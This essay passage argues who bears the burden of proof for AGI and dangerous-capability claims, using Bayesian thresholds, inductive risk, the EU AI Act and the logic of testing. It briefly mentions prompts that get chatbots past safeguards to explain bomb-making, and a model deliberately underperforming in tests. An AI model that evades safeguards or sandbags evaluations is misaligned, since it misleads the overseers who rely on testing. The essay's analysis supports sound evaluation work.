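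Because AGI has no agreed definition, people argue about who must prove an AGI claim without agreeing on what must be proved. The developer has the model, the records of its training and the money to test it. It is therefore fair to put the burden of proof on the developer, which also gives the developer a reason to publish what it knows.

### "This is not AGI" is also a claim

Outside court there is usually no judge to assign a burden of proof, but one can often tell who bears it from what happens if nobody is persuaded. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, take an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and an opponent is against it. If the investor stays in doubt, the investor doesn't invest, and the opponent gets his way without having said anything. The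 owner therefore bears the risk of nonpersuasion. Silence is still somewhat risky for the opponent, because he can't know how weak an argument might persuade the investor.

In this example the default is that nothing happens, but with AI the default varies. A newspaper reader who remains in doubt about Astra goes on as before. If a safety team remains in doubt about a new model, the default may be that the company releases it, and then doubt favors the people who think it harmless.

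Walton and Macagno define the overall burden in a discussion by the participants, the thesis that each must prove or cast into doubt, and the standard of proof. Ideally, people settle all three at the start. The argument about AGI in September 2026 had many participants, but they had not agreed on a thesis or a standard of proof.

Walton and Macagno also distinguish a dispute, in which the sides defend opposite theses, from a dissent, in which one side defends a thesis and the other only doubts it and so has nothing to prove. Marcus's first reply to Huang was a dissent. Halperin's "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" was an assertion, so it needs a definition and evidence, as Huang's claim does. The ARC Prize Foundation neither dissented nor made an assertion of this kind when it wrote that it was "not claiming" that Astra is AGI.

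It's easy to slide from doubting a claim to denying it. A critic who says "you haven't shown that this is AGI" may be right because of a single gap in the evidence. To conclude "so it isn't AGI," the critic has to show that the system lacks something the definition requires. This is hard because a system can fail a test for reasons other than a missing ability. Doubt alone is also open to abuse, since a critic who never names a standard can raise it after every success. Supporters of AGI claims often accuse skeptics of this. A fair critic would say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

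The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that legal burdens of proof belong in everyday argument. A court needs a threshold because it has to make a decision. Two people discussing whether a machine is intelligent often only want to adjust how confident they are, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that one can't tell whether an argument is relevant or fallacious without some idea of what the discussion is meant to settle.

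Hahn and Oaksford propose instead judging an argument by how much it should change a listener's degree of belief. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, applied this to a textbook fallacy, "nobody has proved that it's false, so it's true." They argue that some arguments of this form are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Large trials would very probably detect a common and serious side effect of a drug, so finding none is good evidence that the drug is safe. By contrast, "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist" is weak evidence for ghosts, because nobody could be expected to have such a proof even if there were none. "Nobody has shown that Astra falls short of AGI" is somewhere in between. Its strength depends on how hard people have looked, and the AGI Society found that nobody has yet looked using many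 of the proposed tests.

Hahn and Oaksford seem right about the newspaper reader, who can think that AGI has probably arrived, or probably hasn't, without having to decide either way. A panel ruling on a contract does have to decide, and so does a company considering whether to release a model.

### Two popular rules

People who argue about AGI often appeal to the rule that whoever asserts must prove. Making a claim takes almost no effort and checking one can take a lot, so if listeners had to disprove everything they heard, anyone could keep them busy forever. The speaker has to produce evidence only once a listener challenges the claim. *A formal model of legal proofs standard and burdens* (2010) describes a scheme in which the listener has a burden of questioning, and a claim that the listener lets pass counts as conceded.

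But nearly any position can be reworded as an assertion. "AGI has arrived" is an assertion, and so is "the best systems still lack some ability that general intelligence requires." If neither side can prove its assertion, the rule doesn't determine who loses. Courts don't apply the rule strictly, since a defendant who pleads self-defense makes the assertion and the prosecution has to disprove it. The rule also doesn't account for what is at stake. A worker who says that a gas valve may be leaking shouldn't have to prove it before someone shuts the valve.

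The other popular rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation, astral projection and visits by alien spacecraft. He never defined "extraordinary". In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that people have since used the phrase to dismiss anything outside the mainstream.

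Deming reviews older definitions of "extraordinary." Marcello Truzzi, who put forward a similar slogan a few years before Sagan, defined an extraordinary event as an unexpected one, but different people expect different things. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace called an event extraordinary if it belonged to a very small class, such as drawing the one black ball from an urn of a million balls. That definition is precise, but scientists seldom know how large the relevant classes are. Deming prefers the account in David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles, in which a claim is extraordinary only if a huge amount of evidence supports its exact opposite. An example is the claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when released. A claim isn't extraordinary just because it is new or contradicts what most experts think. The countless stones people had seen fall before anyone built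 an airplane were not evidence against powered flight, because a stone has no engine or wings.

If a program similar to Astra fell short of AGI, that is some evidence about Astra, just as a crash of last year's airplane is some evidence about this year's. Deming's criterion excludes this evidence because it requires the earlier trials to be identical in every respect. Earlier programs were different from Astra, as stones are different from airplanes, so by this criterion the claim that Astra is an AGI is not extraordinary. The criterion is too lenient, because no two trials are ever identical. Even the lead in Hume's example is a different piece each time.

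He also takes "extraordinary evidence" to mean a very large number of observations, so that it would take a million and one floating pieces of lead to outweigh a million falling ones. But a million careless observations can share one mistake, and a single careful experiment can be stronger evidence than all of them. The rule is more useful if it means that the less probable a claim was beforehand, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. That evidence can look ordinary. For example, when a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though that number had only one chance in a million of winning, because the newspaper would almost never have printed that number if another one had won.

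### The arithmetic of accepting a claim

The rule for updating a probability is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, the measure of strength described earlier, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

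The numbers in this example are made up, because nobody has measured these quantities for Astra or any other model. A committee has agreed on a definition of AGI and thinks a certain system has a 0.2 probability of meeting it. The system then passes a test that it would be five times as likely to pass if it met the definition as if it did not. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 1.25, or a probability of 1.25/2.25, which is about 0.56. The committee should now think the system is slightly more likely than not to be an AGI.

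People often ignore how probable a claim was before they saw the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspect whose blood matches a stain at the scene of a crime, when 5% of unrelated people would also match. If the probability that the blood is his was only 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, not to 95% as people might assume. Similarly, if only one in twenty systems without general intelligence would pass a benchmark, passing it does not by itself give a system a 95% chance of being an AGI.

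A probability of 0.56 doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Someone who accepts the claim risks accepting a falsehood, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false acceptance). Someone who rejects it risks rejecting a truth, at an expected cost of p × C(false rejection). Accepting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, and a little algebra turns that condition into a threshold:

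p > C(false acceptance) / (C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as in an ordinary civil case. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 0.9. (A fuller calculation would also include the benefits of being right.) The table applies the formula to three decisions that someone might base on the same AGI claim. Its figures for how bad each mistake is are again illustrative.

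| Decision | Cost of false acceptance : cost of false rejection | Threshold | Result at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a headline that AGI has arrived | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | Accept |
| End a partner's rights under a contract | 9 : 1 | 0.9 | Do not accept |
| Add safeguards in case the claim is true | 1 : 9 | 0.1 | Act on it |

The contract has a high threshold because wrongly confirming AGI would be harder for the companies to correct than wrongly refusing to confirm it. Under the 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost income and rights if a panel had wrongly confirmed AGI, while a panel that wrongly refused could have looked again after the next model. When the decision is about safeguards, a wrong confirmation is the easier mistake to correct. Unnecessary safeguards are a nuisance, but a company can remove them later, whereas it can't undo a disaster that happens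 because safeguards were missing.

In the safety case, the committee's prior of 0.2 was above the threshold of 0.1 before anyone ran a test. The safeguards should therefore have been in place from the start, and only evidence that the system is *not* an AGI could change that decision. To bring the probability below 0.1, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio under about 0.44, meaning that the result was less than half as likely from an AGI as from a system that is not one. In the contract case, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 36 in favor of AGI. In both cases, the prior and the consequences of a wrong decision determine who bears the burden of proof, so nobody has to assign it separately.

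To address the objection that the prior is arbitrary, the encyclopedia suggests trying a range of priors to see whether the conclusion changes. In one paternity case, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have had the right genes, and the probability that the defendant was the father was above 0.9 for any prior above about 0.008. In the AGI example, any prior between about 0.02 and 0.64 leads to the same decisions to add the safeguards and leave the contract alone. An enthusiast and a skeptic could disagree strongly about whether the system is an AGI and still agree on both decisions.

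Combining several pieces of evidence is harder. Five independent tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 have a combined ratio of 3,125. But a second benchmark may add almost nothing if the same tuning helped the system pass both, just as a second camera pointed at the same spot adds almost nothing if it records the same face.

Definitions with several parts raise a related difficulty. Suppose two claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. Each passes the civil standard of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Now suppose a definition of AGI requires ten separate abilities, and a panel finds that each is present with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all ten are present is only about 0.35 if the abilities are independent, and higher if they tend to go together. A panel that checks each ability separately and declares AGI when all of them pass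 may be applying a much lower standard than it thinks.

Some legal scholars reject probability thresholds altogether. In one of their examples, which is hard to dismiss, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. The probability that a spectator picked at random didn't pay is just above 0.5, but it would be outrageous for the organizers to win a lawsuit against him on that basis. Many philosophers conclude that proof requires evidence about the particular person, and not just about a group he belongs to. Others answer that all evidence ultimately relies on such groups. We trust an eyewitness, for example, because eyewitnesses of that kind are usually right.

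### Whether the cost of error belongs in science

In the calculation above, the costs of error affect only the threshold. Some philosophers think they also affect what a scientist should count as established. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

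The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed how it arises in studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without exposure, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Douglas argues that researchers should consider what each kind of mistake would do to people outside the laboratory.

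She also finds inductive risk much earlier in the work, in the choice of methods and in judgments about unclear data. AI testers make many such choices, including how many attempts a model gets, whether a nearly correct answer counts, and how much effort to spend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show what it can do. A tester who is afraid of missing a dangerous ability should try hard to elicit it and take partial successes seriously, while one who is checking an advertisement might reasonably insist on success at the first attempt.

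The main objection is that the consequences of a mistake should affect what we do, not what we believe. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. Ernan McMullin likewise thought that those consequences were a matter for whoever applies the science. This seems right about belief, since a disaster's severity doesn't make it more likely. The committee's estimate of 0.56 shouldn't rise to 0.8 because somebody has pointed out what a rogue AGI could do.

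Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that saying a hypothesis has a probability of 0.56 means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 0.56, so a value judgment is still needed. This is clever but not very convincing, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without also accepting a theory about how confident to be.

Douglas has two better replies. The first is that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it, so scientists can't disown the consequences. The second is that the number given to a decision-maker already reflects earlier choices about methods and data, which the decision-maker never sees. The second reply seems to me stronger in principle, but disclosure would partly meet it, because a tester can report how many attempts a model had and what the score would have been under other rules.

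*Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013) offers a way to keep most of what both sides want. It uses a theory on which accepting a claim means taking it as a premise in one's reasoning, which is different from believing it or taking any particular action. The consequences of error can then affect what people accept without affecting what they believe. For example, a safety team can plan on the premise that a model could help someone build a weapon, while thinking that it probably couldn't.

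### Presumed capable, or not ruled out

The European Union has written a burden of this kind into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," though it does not mention AGI. These duties include testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

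A provider whose model reaches the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the duties still apply. The burden of persuasion is therefore on the provider, and the Commission doesn't have to produce test results. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, so falling below it doesn't create the opposite presumption.

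The Act's reasoning is somewhat like suing a spectator at the rodeo, since it draws a conclusion about one model from the class of models that took as much computing to train. But the Act imposes duties, not a punishment, and the provider, unlike the spectator, has plenty of evidence about its own case. It makes sense to give the work of proving to whoever has the information. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides the work similarly for possible treaties between states. A "Prover" tries to show that it is complying, and a "Verifier" examines whatever information is available.

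Another advantage of the threshold is that a provider can count operations, and often predict them, before anyone has tested the finished model. But the count is a weak indicator of what the model can do. GPT-4 was already over the threshold in 2023, by outside estimates, although it was far from AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. The EU wants someone to examine any model over the threshold, but crossing it does not establish how intelligent the model is.

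AI developers have imposed a similar burden on themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous requests. Its safety policy required stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for previous models, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice to cause severe harm.

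The blog Planned Obsolescence had explained earlier how a company could end up in this position. At that time AI models already did as well on a hard test of relevant biology as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up. They did much worse than a PhD researcher on a test of working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, which a company could find reassuring. But if a later model passed the second test, that wouldn't show that an amateur could make a virus with its help, because the amateur might not know what to ask or how to handle a pipette. Failing such a test is good evidence that a model is safe. Once models improve enough to pass, that evidence is gone, and because passing is only weak evidence of danger, there is a period in which the tests support neither conclusion.

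Who bears the burden matters most during this period of doubt. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, describes "if-then commitments," in which a developer promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability. If the promise takes effect only once someone has demonstrated the ability, the burden is on the people who fear it. If it takes effect unless the developer can rule the ability out, the burden is on the developer. The two versions can set the same threshold and still lead to opposite decisions about the same model. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. Such tests would shorten the period of doubt.

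Planned Obsolescence proposed one such test, a randomized trial in which amateurs would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor, and the rest would have only the internet. Success with the mentor would be much harder to dismiss than a high exam score, though people could still disagree about whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

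Acting on a low probability can also do harm. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and a pause deprives everyone of whatever good a model would have done. The blog quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their objection is stronger against a law than against a company's decision about its own product, and stronger against a pause than against a filter. In the formula, all of these harms raise C(false acceptance), which raises the probability needed to justify the precaution.

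Anthropic's decision does not prove that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon. A company with a threshold of 0.1 would add the same safeguards at a probability of 0.11 as at 0.9, so the safeguards alone are very weak evidence of how high the probability was. They are even weaker evidence of whether the model could do most paid jobs.

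## Claims one example can settle and claims it cannot

The claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon covers every possible way of asking it for help. A tester can refute the claim by finding one way that works, but testing alone can never prove it, because nobody can try them all. Whether any amount of testing could prove a claim depends on its logical form, although the stakes determine how strong the evidence should be.

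### Some and all

"Some run of this system breached that network" is an existential claim, which is true if at least one such case exists. One confirmed run proves it, however many other runs failed. "No attack works on this software" is a universal claim, which covers every case in a range. One working attack refutes it, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because the next might still succeed. Similarly, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white" and proves "some swan isn't white", because the second claim is the denial of the first.

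The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his account of science on this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he judged whether a statement was scientific by asking whether observations could contradict it, not whether they could verify it. A verification rule would let in "unicorns exist," which nobody can show to be false because there is always somewhere else to look, and would exclude "all swans are white," which no number of white swans can conclusively verify.

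In a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons*, Popper imagines a theory that some finite sequence of Latin couplets, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. The theory is verifiable in principle, because the Devil might appear, but it is untestable, because a failed recital may only mean that those were the wrong verses. The claim that some prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards and makes it explain how to build a bomb has the same form. That claim is far more plausible, since people have found such prompts for many models, so the form of a claim doesn't tell us how probable it is.

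The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software. He wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." because there are too many possible inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10²² years to check them all. Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness has to come from the program's text. This works for some programs, but nobody knows how to use the numbers a large language model learned in training to prove that no prompt will make it do a certain thing.

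Dijkstra knew he was exaggerating slightly. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all can prove it correct. A claim about "all" cases can therefore be proved when the range is short, as it is for the ten tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list. The difficulty comes from an open range, which is endless or too long for anyone to work through.

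### For every task, some setup

Many people who call a system AGI mean roughly that for every task a person can learn, the system succeeds in some setup. A setup includes the prompts, tools, harness and settings. This claim is universal about tasks and existential about setups. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some" in the 1950s. Mongin's *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* gives Watkins's example as "For every metal there is a melting point."

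No finite set of tests can prove or refute the claim that every metal melts at some temperature. A metal that is still solid at 3,000 degrees may melt at 4,000, and even if every known metal melts, somebody may discover one that doesn't. Likewise, no finite set of results can settle a claim of AGI over an open range of tasks and setups, because a skeptic can answer each success with a harder task and a supporter can answer each failure with a better setup.

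People are nevertheless right to believe that metals have melting points, because physics explains why solids melt when they get hot enough. An all-and-some claim can be well supported if a good theory explains why it holds. No comparably good theory explains which tasks an AI system can learn, so people who argue about AGI have to rely much more on test results.

The AGI claim is also trivially true if a setup may include anything, because the setup could then include the answer. For example, nearly any language model can produce a translation if the prompt already contains the finished translation. The claim is only interesting if it excludes setups in which a person has already done the hard part of the task, and people will disagree about which setups those are.

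### Verifiable, refutable and decidable

Hilary Putnam, Kevin Kelly and other philosophers developed formal learning theory, the study of what an inquirer can learn from an unending series of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a claim verifiable if observations will eventually prove it whenever it is true, refutable if they will eventually disprove it whenever it is false, and decidable if it is both. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and "the first raven is black" is decidable. These labels depend on background assumptions, because proving a claim here means ruling out every alternative the inquirer takes seriously.

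Refutability is a stricter requirement than falsifiability in Popper's sense, which only requires that a claim conflict with some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is non-black." A white first raven would contradict this claim. But if every raven is black, the claim is false and no observation will ever show that it is. A developer could make an AGI claim of the same form. "Astra passes the bar exam, and for every task there is some setup in which it succeeds" is falsifiable, because Astra might fail the exam. If it passes, the rest of the claim is as hard to refute as before. Asking whether anything could falsify an AGI claim is therefore not enough.

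Even a refutable claim can take a very long time to refute. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) discusses this problem and proposes measuring a hypothesis by the share of possible results it rules out. Ten pass-or-fail tests have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible results, and "The system passes every test" rules out all but one. The all-and-some claim about AGI rules out none, because a later setup could always succeed where earlier ones failed. Its denial also rules out none, because the system could always fail at an untried task. Both would therefore score zero on this measure, even after ten million tests.

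Formal learning theory also has a weaker standard, under which the inquirer must eventually settle on the truth but may never know that she has. An ornithologist who believes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't will end up right whether or not all ravens are black. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) call a claim verifiable in the limit if some method settles on it when and only when it is true. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) shows that a claim is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its denial are verifiable in the limit.

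Some claims that seem impossible to settle meet this standard. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of observations fits both hypotheses, since the swans seen so far could all be exceptions. But an inquirer who switches answers whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other color will eventually settle on the right one.

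To deny the AGI claim is to say that there is some learnable task the system cannot do in any setup, and this denial is verifiable in the limit. A skeptic could work through a numbered list of all learnable tasks, always claiming that the system cannot do the first task it hasn't yet done. Whenever the system does that task, the skeptic moves on to the next one it hasn't done. If there really is a task the system cannot do, the skeptic will eventually reach the first such task and stay there. Otherwise, the skeptic will keep moving forever.

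No method does the same for the AGI claim itself. Suppose a supporter has a rule for when to conclude that a system is AGI. Each time the supporter reaches that conclusion, the system might start failing at a new task, in one setup after another. If the supporter never gives up the conclusion and the failures continue forever, the supporter will be wrong. If the supporter does give it up, the system might succeed in the next setup, and the cycle can begin again with another task. The system could then be able to do every task without the supporter ever settling on the conclusion that it is AGI.

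What people call moving the goalposts is partly defensible. A skeptic who names a task, concedes when a system does it and then names another is using a sound method for finding a real limit, but will be wrong every time if there is no limit. In practice, the developer will replace the model long before testing is anywhere near complete.

The table classifies some claims from the argument about AGI. It assumes that observers record results correctly and that the range of setups is open unless the claim restricts it.

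| Claim | Form | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems | Existential | Yes | Only with complete records |
| An AI can build a company worth $1 billion (Huang in March, on Fridman's definition) | Existential | Yes | No |
| Astra solved every task in the original ExploitBench test | Universal, over a fixed list | Yes | Yes |
| AI will do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Fixed list and deadline | Yes, if judges agree | Yes, if judges agree |
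| Anthropic's models before Opus 4 could not significantly help novices make certain weapons | Universal | No | Yes |
| An eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot (Walsh) | Some task, no setup | Only in the limit | No |
| Astra can do any work that needs human intelligence (close to Gubrud's AGI) | Every task, some setup | No | Only in the limit |

If a child solves a puzzle and Astra doesn't, that isn't enough to prove Walsh's claim, even though the claim sounds like an existential one that a single puzzle could prove. The result only shows that Astra failed in one setup, while "cannot" means that it would fail in every setup.

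The classification ignores everything short of certainty. A system that has learned a thousand very different tasks is more likely to manage the next one than a system that has learned two, yet the AGI claim gets the same label in both cases. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1998), called it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific inquiry. He seems right that probability is indispensable here. A claim that no test can prove may still become very probable, and a panel or a safety team can act on it once the probability passes their threshold.

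### Making the claim checkable

One can make an AGI claim easier to check by limiting the tasks, the setups or both.

| | Any suitable setup | One setup, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Any task a person can learn | Neither verifiable nor refutable | Refutable |
| A fixed list of tasks | Verifiable | Decidable |

If a claim covers a fixed list of tasks, succeeding at every task proves it, but failing at one doesn't refute it while other setups remain untried. If the developer instead fixes the setup beforehand, including the model version, harness, instructions and number of attempts, failing at a single learnable task refutes the claim. If both the tasks and the setup are fixed, testing can settle whether the claim is true.

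The setup also needs a time limit. *Computational Epistemology*, a Carnegie Mellon page about Kelly's field, notes that "this program will never halt" is refutable but not verifiable, since anyone watching the program run can only see that it hasn't halted yet. Likewise, without a deadline, nobody could establish that an AI agent has failed at a task while it is still working.

Each of these limits changes what the claim means. Saghir observes in *The verification asymmetry* that engineers limit their claims in this way all the time. They can't prove that a bridge will never fail, but they can show that it withstands a specific load under specific conditions, and the gap between the two is the remaining risk. That risk is tolerable for a bridge because engineers know roughly what loads to expect, whereas a list of ten tasks is a much worse guide to all the tasks that people can learn.

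Holding the setup fixed turns the claim into "This setup succeeds at every learnable task." That is a much stronger claim than most supporters of AGI want to make, and a single accidental failure would refute it. No one has learned every task that people can learn, so it isn't obvious that an AI system should have to do so on the first try. A fair version would give the system time to study and practice and would tolerate some failures, but someone would have to decide how much practice and how many failures to allow.

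Supporters can also reply that the setup was bad, and sometimes they will be right. Their revised claim, that the system succeeds under suitable conditions, resembles the "normally X" claims common in biology and medicine. Glymour (2002) argues in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses* that inquirers can verify or refute at least some of these claims in the limit, even though they keep revising what counts as normal. He also warns that someone who answers every counterexample with stronger conditions can leave the claim with no content, and that we may reasonably doubt that such a person is serious. Supporters can avoid this by describing the new setup before the next test and accepting the result.

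### Luck and rates of success

A confirmed success proves that a system did something once, but people who say that a system *can* do something usually mean more than that. Few coaches, for example, would conclude that a person can make a half-court basketball shot because they made one once.

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a model from educational testing that accounts for accidental failures and successes. A test-taker who has the necessary skills fails with probability *s* (a "slip"), and one who lacks them succeeds with probability *g* (a "guess"). One success therefore multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skills by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and one failure multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*).

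One success is strong evidence of a skill when a system without that skill would be very unlikely to succeed. As an illustration, suppose a skilled test-taker slips with a probability of 0.1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an unskilled one guesses correctly with a probability of 0.25, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skill by only 3.6. If a system with no hacking skill has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking into a secure network, and the probability of a slip is the same, one break-in multiplies the odds of skill by 900,000, while one failure divides them by only about ten.

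How much one success proves also depends on the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, and more than a 99% chance in five hundred. A 1% success rate is alarming in an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught, because one success may be enough, but a bookkeeper who gets the accounts right 1% of the time is useless. With enough attempts, even Fridman's billion-dollar company could come about mostly by luck, for example if a million AI systems each started a business.

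An ability claim therefore needs a success rate, such as "this system, in this setup, completes this task in more than 90% of attempts." Saghir overlooks this when he lists "this drug treats this condition" as an existential claim, a kind he says a single example can verify. A patient who takes the drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, so a clinical trial has to compare recovery rates with and without the drug.

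Claims about rates don't fit the original definitions, because no finite set of results logically contradicts them. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time could still land tails a million times in a row, though nobody who saw that would believe the 90% figure. Genin and Kelly therefore give a statistical definition. A claim is verifiable in chance if, for any risk of error one chooses, some method has at most that probability of accepting the claim when it is false. If the claim is true, the same method's probability of accepting it must approach 100% as the sample grows. This definition assumes that attempts are independent and made under the same conditions.

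"The success rate is above 90%" is verifiable in this sense, although it takes more attempts the closer the true rate is to 90%. "The success rate is exactly 90%" is refutable but not verifiable, since no sample can rule out a rate of 90.0001%. For the same reason, nobody can verify that a model never does something, but a tester can verify that it does so less than once in a million requests. A model within that limit that answers a billion requests a day could still do it almost a thousand times a day.

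### Saying that a model can't

The claim that a model cannot do X means that no prompt, tool or harness would get it to do X, at least within some reasonable limit on help. One success refutes the claim, and anyone could produce it years later with the same model. For example, testers who had tried only the weaker of Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 might have concluded that the model couldn't get close to the maximum score.

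The strength of evidence that a system lacks an ability therefore depends on how hard testers tried to elicit it. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that a result is not good evidence for a hypothesis if the test would very probably have produced no sign that the hypothesis was false, even if it were. If a tester gives up after three prompts, the test was probably too weak to reveal a hidden ability.

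Suppose two teams each think, before testing, that there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the model has it, the first team's test has a 20% chance of finding it, and the second team's has a 95% chance. Neither finds anything. Assuming a model without the ability never passes either test, the first team should now think there is a 44% chance that the model has it, and the second about 5%. Both teams could truthfully report that they "found no evidence of this ability", so a reader needs to know how likely each test was to find it.

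Trying hard means varying the approach as well as repeating it. Jo and Wilson point out that the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context systematically shift a model's performance. A hundred runs with the same badly worded prompt may all fail for the same reason, so ten quite different approaches would usually be a better test. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case even failures across varied approaches could be misleading.

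Testers can avoid some of these problems by claiming less. "Five specialists spent a month with these tools and did not get the model to do X" is a claim about the past that anyone with the records can check. It is much weaker than "the model cannot do X," and how reassuring it is depends on who might try next. A month of work by five specialists is probably more effort than a curious teenager would put in, but less than a government could.

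The same standard applies to skeptics of AGI. Until Walsh names the trivial things he thinks Astra cannot do, nobody can look for a setup in which Astra does them. If he named one, and many capable people failed to get Astra to do it after months of trying, that would be strong evidence for his claim.

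## From tested tasks to all tasks

Anyone who claims that a system can do most tasks must generalize from tested tasks to untested ones. Statisticians know how to do this when the tested tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the claim covers.

### What a perfect record shows

Suppose a system completes n tasks without a failure, and that the tasks are independent random draws from some larger set. Let p be the share of that set on which the system would fail. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a perfect record very unlikely, so we can reject every p for which this probability is below 5%, the usual convention. The highest p that remains is the solution of

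(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Surgeons might otherwise conclude that an operation has no risk of a complication because none of their patients has had it. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and uses it for samples of more than 30.

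A system that passes 300 tests without a failure therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000, it would need to pass about 30,000 without a failure. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks aren't a random sample, but even if they were, a system that did all ten could still fail on up to 26% of the tasks they came from.

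The 5% is how often the method goes wrong when the true failure rate is at the bound. It doesn't mean that a particular system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on the prior.

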